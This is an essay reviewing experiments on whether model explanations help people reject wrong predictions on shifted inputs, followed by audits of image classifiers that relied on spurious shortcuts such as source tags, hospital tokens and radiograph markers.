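In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) asked people for individual decisions on inputs that differed from the training data. Unlike a decision about deployment, these show which predictions people would reject. Two tasks used records of American defendants. In ICPSR, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in COMPAS, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, BIOS, they chose a person's profession from five options after reading a short biography.

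The researchers trained linear models on defendants aged at least 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the shifted inputs. Each task had 1,296 participants, 216 in each of six conditions, and every participant judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases.

The table gives accuracy in percent for people who never saw the model and for the model on the same cases.

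| Task | People alone, familiar | Model, familiar | People alone, shifted | Model, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| COMPAS | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| BIOS | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

In three of the six conditions, participants saw the model's prediction with its most important features highlighted while they made their decisions. In one of these, participants could also edit the input and watch the prediction change. In two other conditions, they saw explanations only during a short training phase.

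On familiar inputs, people were less accurate than the model in every condition. The difference was smaller on shifted inputs, and in the ICPSR task people sometimes did slightly better than the model, though never significantly. The smaller difference is little evidence that explanations help, because the gap also narrowed for people who worked alone. Their accuracy fell by 5.0 points on younger ICPSR defendants, while the model's fell by 13.4.

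Participants in the ICPSR task agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions when the inputs were shifted. The same decrease occurred among people who never saw the predictions, so at least part of it came from a difference between people's own judgements and the model's, not from participants suspecting that the model was unreliable on those inputs.

On shifted inputs in all three tasks, people who saw predictions with explanations generally gave the same wrong answer as the model more often than people who worked alone. Liu and colleagues didn't include a condition with predictions but no explanations, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the highlighted features and how much from seeing the prediction.

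Compared with static highlights, the interactive display did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce how often people agreed with wrong predictions. People still found the interactive display more useful in the two tasks about defendants.

### Agreement and reliance

Agreement with a wrong prediction is an imperfect measure of reliance because a person might have made the same mistake on her own. Suppose a network grades 50 X-ray films incorrectly. A radiologist working alone would give ten of them the same wrong grade and grade the other 40 correctly. After seeing the network's grades, she agrees with 18 of them, or 36%, but seeing them changed her answer on only eight films.

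Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe a design that measures responses to wrong advice and right advice separately. People answer once without advice and again with it. Relative self-reliance is the fraction of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer. In the example, it is 32/40, or 0.80. Relative AI reliance is the fraction of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer.

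An earlier experiment that Casolin and colleagues cite found that highlighting features made people better at accepting right advice from an AI (relative AI reliance) but did not significantly change how well they resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance). If this carries over to shifted inputs, it is a serious limitation, because an explanation would have to expose the wrong advice.

Casolin and colleagues tested explanations based on features, examples or both with 274 participants. None of the three improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Participants relied more on wrong advice when the explanations included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. However, another image-classification experiment that Casolin and colleagues cite found that examples helped people identify wrong advice.

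People may also rely on a model most where it is least reliable. Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance under covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!*. According to Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, that study surprisingly found that people relied more on the model for out-of-distribution inputs, where it performed worse. One possible reason is that people also find unfamiliar cases hard. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for biographies. Participants agreed with the model slightly more on the shifted texts, perhaps because these were short and gave them less information.

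### Clinicians with a biased model

Crowdworkers have little training in predicting reoffending, so results from them may not apply to a radiologist. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them received predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

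Clinicians read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were based on the patients' images.

Jabbour and colleagues found that showing clinicians the standard model's predictions and explanations raised their diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over baseline. The biased model's predictions without explanations lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the same baseline. Adding explanations to the biased predictions improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but this change was not statistically significant and accuracy stayed below baseline.

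This result does not rule out a small benefit from explanations. But even if the 2.3 points are real, explanations would offset only about a fifth of the harm, and the clinicians would still have done better without the model.

The design has an advantage over a natural shift because the researchers knew the biased model was defective and could compare its effect with a sound model's. However, the bias was artificial, and a written case description gives a clinician less information than seeing the patient would. The experiment also compared explanations with no explanations, so it does not show whether a lower, recalibrated confidence score would have prevented more of the harm.

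### Nothing to add, or information left unused

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, people may have overlooked the information in it, or it may have contained nothing they didn't already know. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's value framework can distinguish these two cases. They applied it to two earlier experiments, one in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and another in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive.

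For the positive-or-negative task, the researchers calculated how much an ideal agent could improve people's decisions made without explanations by also using the explanation. The potential improvement was close to zero in almost every case. The experiment found similarly small effects, with accuracy changing by between −2 and +1 percentage points across two datasets and four types of explanation.

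The control condition in that experiment showed participants the model's confidence, so the experiment is a rare test of what explanations add to a confidence score, and they added practically nothing. But the inputs were not shifted, and the task was easy for people, who were right about 82% of the time on beer reviews without help, according to the figures Liu and colleagues collected.

People found deceptive reviews much harder, and were right only about 51% of the time on their own. On this task, the explanations alone could have supplied more of the useful information that people's unaided decisions lacked, roughly 26% to 39%. The table shows how much each type of explanation improved accuracy compared with showing only the prediction.

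| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heat map | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Heat map with randomly highlighted words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

People gained 10 points from the LIME heat map and 7 from the random one, which contained no information about the review or the model. We can therefore credit at most three points to which words LIME highlighted, and the true figure could be smaller because the intervals overlap. People seem not to have used most of the information in the real heat maps.

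The wider evidence on unshifted data is no more encouraging. Guo, Ustun and Hullman report that a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Designers can't use such an average to decide which problem to solve, because it combines tasks in which explanations had nothing to add with tasks in which people failed to use them.

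### Do explanations raise trust regardless of their content?

These results may arise because people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. The random heat maps support this account. The added trust would help people when the model is usually right and harm them when it is usually wrong.

For a choice between two answers, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $r$ the fraction of its right predictions that a person accepts, and $w$ the fraction of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is

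$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If an explanation raises both $r$ and $w$ by $\delta$, her accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = \delta\,(2a - 1)$$

The model for deceptive reviews was right about 87% of the time, so for random heat maps to raise people's accuracy by 7 points, people would have to agree with the model about 9.5 points more often. The same increase in agreement would raise accuracy by only 1 point with a model that is right 55% of the time, and would lower it by about 2 points with one that is right 40% of the time. An explanation that people merely find reassuring can therefore improve their accuracy in a test on familiar data but reduce it on data from a new hospital.

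Random highlights could also have worked by making people read the reviews more carefully. That seems less likely, because people who judged the reviews alone did hardly better than chance, and closer reading would probably not have helped them much.

The formula also shows why people's accuracy is a poor measure of blind agreement in the ICPSR task. The model was right on 55.0% of the younger defendants, so even a large increase in blind agreement would barely have changed people's accuracy. A researcher has to record responses to right and wrong predictions separately to detect such an increase.

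Explanations don't always reassure people, however. In the dog-breed experiment, unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated the spurious model lower than participants who saw only predictions.

### Do users know which features are irrelevant?

Another account is that people do look at the content of explanations but can't judge it. Chen and colleagues proved that an explanation cannot reveal errors to someone with no intuition about the task. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues asked 15 participants to think aloud, which gives some idea of how such judgements go wrong.

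One participant rejected a prediction because the model treated a drug offence, which the participant considered minor, as a sign that the defendant would violate the terms of release. Another wondered why a violent offence counted in a defendant's favour. The researchers suggest that people accused of serious crimes may be more careful because a violation would have worse consequences for them. If so, the pattern was real and the participant was wrong to doubt it.

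In the main experiment, participants named the features that had most influenced their decisions. In the ICPSR task, those who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three features most strongly correlated with the outcome. In the COMPAS task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Race correlated with the outcome in that dataset, so naming it was not necessarily an error. Liu and colleagues worry that interaction reinforced existing biases.

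The biography task drew more on everyday knowledge than the ICPSR task did. Pilot participants could explain why "PhD" suggested a professor and "surgery" a surgeon, and they felt more confident. In the main experiment, predictions with explanations made people significantly more accurate on familiar biographies and, in most comparisons, on shifted ones. People may have benefited because they could judge the features, but they may also have simply deferred to the model, which was 8 to 21 points more accurate than people working alone.

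The failures occurred even though the explanations were faithful. The highlights in all three tasks came directly from the coefficients of linear models, so they showed what the model used. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people struggled to find the mistakes of a linear house-price model even when they could see its coefficients.

This account explains the clinicians' results less well. They knew far more about respiratory disease than crowdworkers know about reoffending, yet explanations did not reliably keep the biased model from misleading them. Once a clinician notices an irrelevant part of an image, she may easily recognise it as irrelevant, but she also has to believe that the highlighted area influenced the prediction and then decide what her own diagnosis would be without it.

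### Warnings, practice and incentives

If people overlook useful information, better preparation might help, but the only evidence that a warning helps comes from the concept scores in the dog-breed experiment. A concept score names the suspected feature, so warned participants know what to look for and have a number to check. With a SmoothGrad map, participants have to find the feature in a pattern of bright pixels, and the warning did not change their median ratings.

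Liu and colleagues gave most participants five or six practice cases with explanations and the right answers, plus a short quiz about which features mattered. Practice alone did not make people significantly more accurate in any task than working without the model. Six cases may be too few, since the random forest that used explanations successfully needed hundreds of labelled examples.

People might also make more effort to check explanations if good performance earned a larger reward. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies which found that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against its benefit. In those studies, people were more willing to engage with explanations when the reward was larger, and explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they were easy to understand. In Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, however, explanations with examples seemed easier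 to interpret but were still associated with more reliance on wrong advice. Being easy to understand is apparently not enough if an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

Another remedy is to have people decide in advance on which kinds of input to trust a classifier. Lai and colleagues tested this with 240 crowdworkers and a classifier of toxic comments. Participants searched for a keyword, looked at the classifier's predictions on comments containing it, and made the keyword a rule if the predictions seemed reliable. The system then acted on the classifier's predictions only for comments covered by a rule.

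The rules increased precision, the fraction of flagged comments that were toxic, both for a classifier trained on the same community's comments and for one trained on other data. The second classifier started out much worse, however, and even with the rules it did not beat a filter that used keywords alone. Explanations helped people find rules more efficiently.

This task suits people better in one respect, because they can look at many predictions before deciding. A radiologist could similarly examine 50 tagged films and decide to refer every prediction that relies on the tag. She would be estimating how often such predictions are right, which she can't learn from a single heat map.

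### Combining shift, confidence and explanations

None of these experiments directly compares explanations with a repaired confidence score on shifted inputs. The review experiment with a confidence control had no shift, while Liu and colleagues tested a real shift but did not show participants the model's confidence. Adebayo and colleagues' control group saw only predictions. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that users in practice often face data from unknown distributions.

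A suitable experiment could take knee films from the first hospital and from a new one, and randomly assign radiologists to one of four displays:

- the prediction with its original confidence score;
- the prediction with a score recalibrated on labelled films from the new hospital;
- the recalibrated score and an attribution map;
- the recalibrated score and a random map that looks equally convincing.

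Comparing the first two displays would show how much recalibration helps. Adding the attribution map would show whether it helps beyond recalibration, and comparing it with the random map would show how much of that improvement depends on the attribution map's content. The researchers would also need to record how often people reject correct predictions, since someone who rejects every prediction catches every error.

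The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose radiologists reject 40% of wrong predictions when they see the recalibrated score and 45% when they also see the map. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level would require about 1,500 judgements of wrong predictions for each display, and more if judgements by the same person tend to agree. The 216 people in each ICPSR condition judged only about 970 wrong predictions on shifted inputs. Radiologists are harder to recruit than crowdworkers, so a hospital might reasonably begin with a calculation like Guo, Ustun and Hullman's, and run the experiment only if the maps contain information that the recalibrated score and the radiologists' own readings lack.

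## Audits of real models that relied on spurious features

Researchers deliberately built defects into the models in the planted-feature experiments and the biased model shown to clinicians. Other models have learned shortcuts that nobody intended. Four well-documented audits of such models differ in what first revealed the problem: an explanation, a fall in accuracy on outside data, or a suspicion about the training data. An explanation adds less if the auditors already knew that something was wrong. To show that an explanation revealed a failure that confidence hid, an audit would also have to report the model's confidence on the affected inputs.

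### A source tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image from statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses in held-out photographs with excellent accuracy, so the test results gave no reason for suspicion.

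The researchers explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received a contribution of 2 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 0.4 and 0.2. At the end, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output.

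The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction weakened considerably and the neural network's barely changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". They call this reliance on the tag a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was responding to the questioners' facial expressions.

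This is the only one of the four audits in which an explanation came first. The conditions were favourable because a random sample of ten horse photographs had an 89% chance of including at least one with a tag, and a tag is easy to recognise as not part of the horse.

The neural network also relied on a shortcut. It needed square images, so software padded the photographs at the borders, and the network learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from padding that continued a plain blue sky. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only when SpRAy grouped the maps into clusters, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. As in the experiment in which a classifier was trained on explanations, the maps contained information that people had missed.

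The paper's main text reports neither calibration nor accuracy on photographs from another source. The editing results suggest that the classifier would be less confident on some horses without a tag, which could serve as a warning. But confidence would not reveal the error if a tag led the classifier to confidently label a car as a horse.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks that detect pneumonia work at other hospitals, so their audit first found a fall in accuracy. AUROC here measures how well a network ranks films with pneumonia above films without it, not how well it ranks right predictions above wrong ones. A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The 95% confidence interval for Indiana was wide, 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39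 of its films showed pneumonia.

The researchers could also see a problem without the Indiana films. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Its score on the two sets combined was higher because pneumonia was almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai, so a network could rank films well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using the images, scored 0.861.

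The researchers made heat maps only for their separate hospital-identifying network, which had learned to detect a metal token. This network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The token was not essential, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The maps show that the films contain clues to their origin, but not which clues the pneumonia network used.

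To test whether a network would exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients each. In every set, half the patients came from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
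|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the rates became more unequal, the networks did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut, and finding it did not require explanations of their predictions.

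Of the four audits, only this one reports calibration in its main text. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 0.047 when a network trained at Mount Sinai scored NIH films, and 10.4 when the training and test sites were swapped. If the slope relates observed frequency to predicted probability, 0.047 means that films with a predicted probability 10 percentage points higher showed pneumonia only about half a point more often. The probabilities were clearly miscalibrated, but much of the error may have come from the difference in prevalence between the sites, and prior correction could reduce that part. Without heat maps of the pneumonia network, the audit cannot show whether explanations would have exposed errors that the network's scores concealed.

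### Hip fractures and scanners

Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained an image classifier on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. It detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78, and the same image features identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00. A model given only hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, detected fractures better than the image classifier, with an AUROC of 0.89.

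To test for reliance on these variables, the researchers kept the 207 test films with fractures and chose films without fractures from patients who were similar to those with fractures in more and more respects. They did not use heat maps or films from an outside hospital for this test.

| Variables matched | AUROC of the image classifier |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
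| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching changes which films are in the test without changing the films themselves, so it does not isolate the effect of any one variable. But it can reveal a shortcut that isn't confined to one part of the image. For example, a scanner may affect the contrast of every pixel, and a heat map that highlighted the hip would not show whether the classifier used the bone or the contrast.

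The classifier's design made a shortcut likely. It received only ten numbers summarising each film's features, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. The researchers had also shrunk the films to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have removed the detail needed to see a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to an earlier model by Gale and colleagues, which located the hip joint first and examined it at higher resolution. Its AUROC was 0.99 before and after matching, although fewer variables were available to match. The test can therefore provide evidence that a model does not rely on a shortcut, whereas many heat maps in the planted-feature experiments wrongly flagged normal models.

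A model's reliance on patient variables also affects how much its score adds to a doctor's other information. In a simulation, patient data alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Adding the image score as if it were independent of those data raised the AUROC to 0.84, but a model trained on both together reached 0.86. A doctor who treats the score as entirely new evidence may count the patient's age or recent fall twice.

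### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also began with a suspicion, because many developers had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive films from one source and negative films from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers had mostly published instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves, so the auditors had to recreate them.

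One of the two datasets combined 408 positive X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The other took both positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, which seemed safer. Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other one, losing between 47% and 60% of their advantage over chance.

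DeGrave and colleagues also considered other causes of the fall. Simpler models generalised no better. The gap remained even when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so normal-looking lungs in some infected patients do not fully explain it.

The auditors then explained the models' predictions with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. The auditors also trained generative networks to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. These networks altered the lungs, as they should, but also the markers and borders.

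The auditors then confirmed this reliance by altering the films. In one test, they swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which raised its probability from about one in a million to almost exactly 0.50. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63, but its probability only fell from above 0.9999 to 0.99, which shows that a confidence score near 1 can hide a large change in the evidence behind it. When the auditors instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect than the markers.

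The maps were most useful when they highlighted the patients' shoulders at the top of positive films. This led the auditors to move the shoulders in a negative film up to the top corners, which raised its log odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5, although its predicted probability stayed below 1%. The auditors might not have tried this test without the maps, because a person is less likely to suspect the position of the shoulders than a text marker.

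DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data can also miss a shortcut. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative films in a similar way in both datasets, so some of the accuracy that remained on outside data may also have come from shortcuts. They conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before deploying a model in a clinic. Their audit supports using explanations to find the cause of a failure, but it does not show that explanations would have revealed the failure without the other evidence. The paper's main text does not report calibration, so readers also cannot tell from it whether the model's confidence gave any warning.

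### Sound-looking explanations and checks on the data

A heat map that highlights the right region can be falsely reassuring. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the X-ray. Heat maps from LRP matched areas that radiologists considered important for COVID-19, yet the experiments still showed dataset bias. A heat map shows where the classifier found evidence but doesn't identify the feature it used, which could be the sharpness of the lungs if the positive X-rays are sharper than the negative ones.

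Researchers can look for such differences before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that respond only to a chosen property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate a dataset's positive films from its negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectors found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can find only the properties that researchers think to test, and it does not show whether a particular model uses them.

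*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends checking the data first. It cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to use a shortcut, in a demonstration that people often cite alongside these audits. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

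Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten predictions from a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. The ten included a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

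The explanations probably helped, but the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Seventeen students distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, and the researchers had included two revealing errors. The students also did not see a confidence score.

The newsgroup classifier from the same paper relied on a shortcut that nobody had planted. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with a cleaned version trained without many of the misleading words. The cleaned version was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Crowdworkers who saw explanations were good at picking the cleaned version, while anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong one. But the researchers already knew about the misleading words, and the crowdworkers only had to choose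 between two classifiers.

### Limits of the case evidence

These cases show that ordinary training can produce models with serious shortcuts and that explanations can help people identify them, but not how often explanations succeed. If 100 teams inspected heat maps of defective models and only five found a shortcut and published it, a reader of the published cases would see five successes and none of the 95 failures. Explanations missed the padding shortcut, and this is one of the rare misses to be reported. It was published because another method later found the shortcut.

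The audits also had no comparison group. No similar team examined the same models without explanations, and no auditors were given a mix of sound and flawed models and asked to tell them apart. The audits therefore cannot show how often explanations raise false alarms. Measuring that requires controlled experiments, such as those with planted features.

Prior knowledge was important in all three medical audits. The researchers knew that hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, and DeGrave and colleagues knew that their positive and negative films came from different sources. An engineer who receives a finished network without its training data would have less information to guide an audit.

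The auditors in all four cases had also trained the models, so they could build comparison models, retrain on altered data and run as many tests as they liked. A hospital that buys a commercial system usually cannot do this, but it can still paste a tag onto a film or compare the system's accuracy on matched patients. If it also records the confidence score of each wrong prediction before anyone looks at a heat map, its audit can show whether the heat maps revealed errors that the confidence scores did not.
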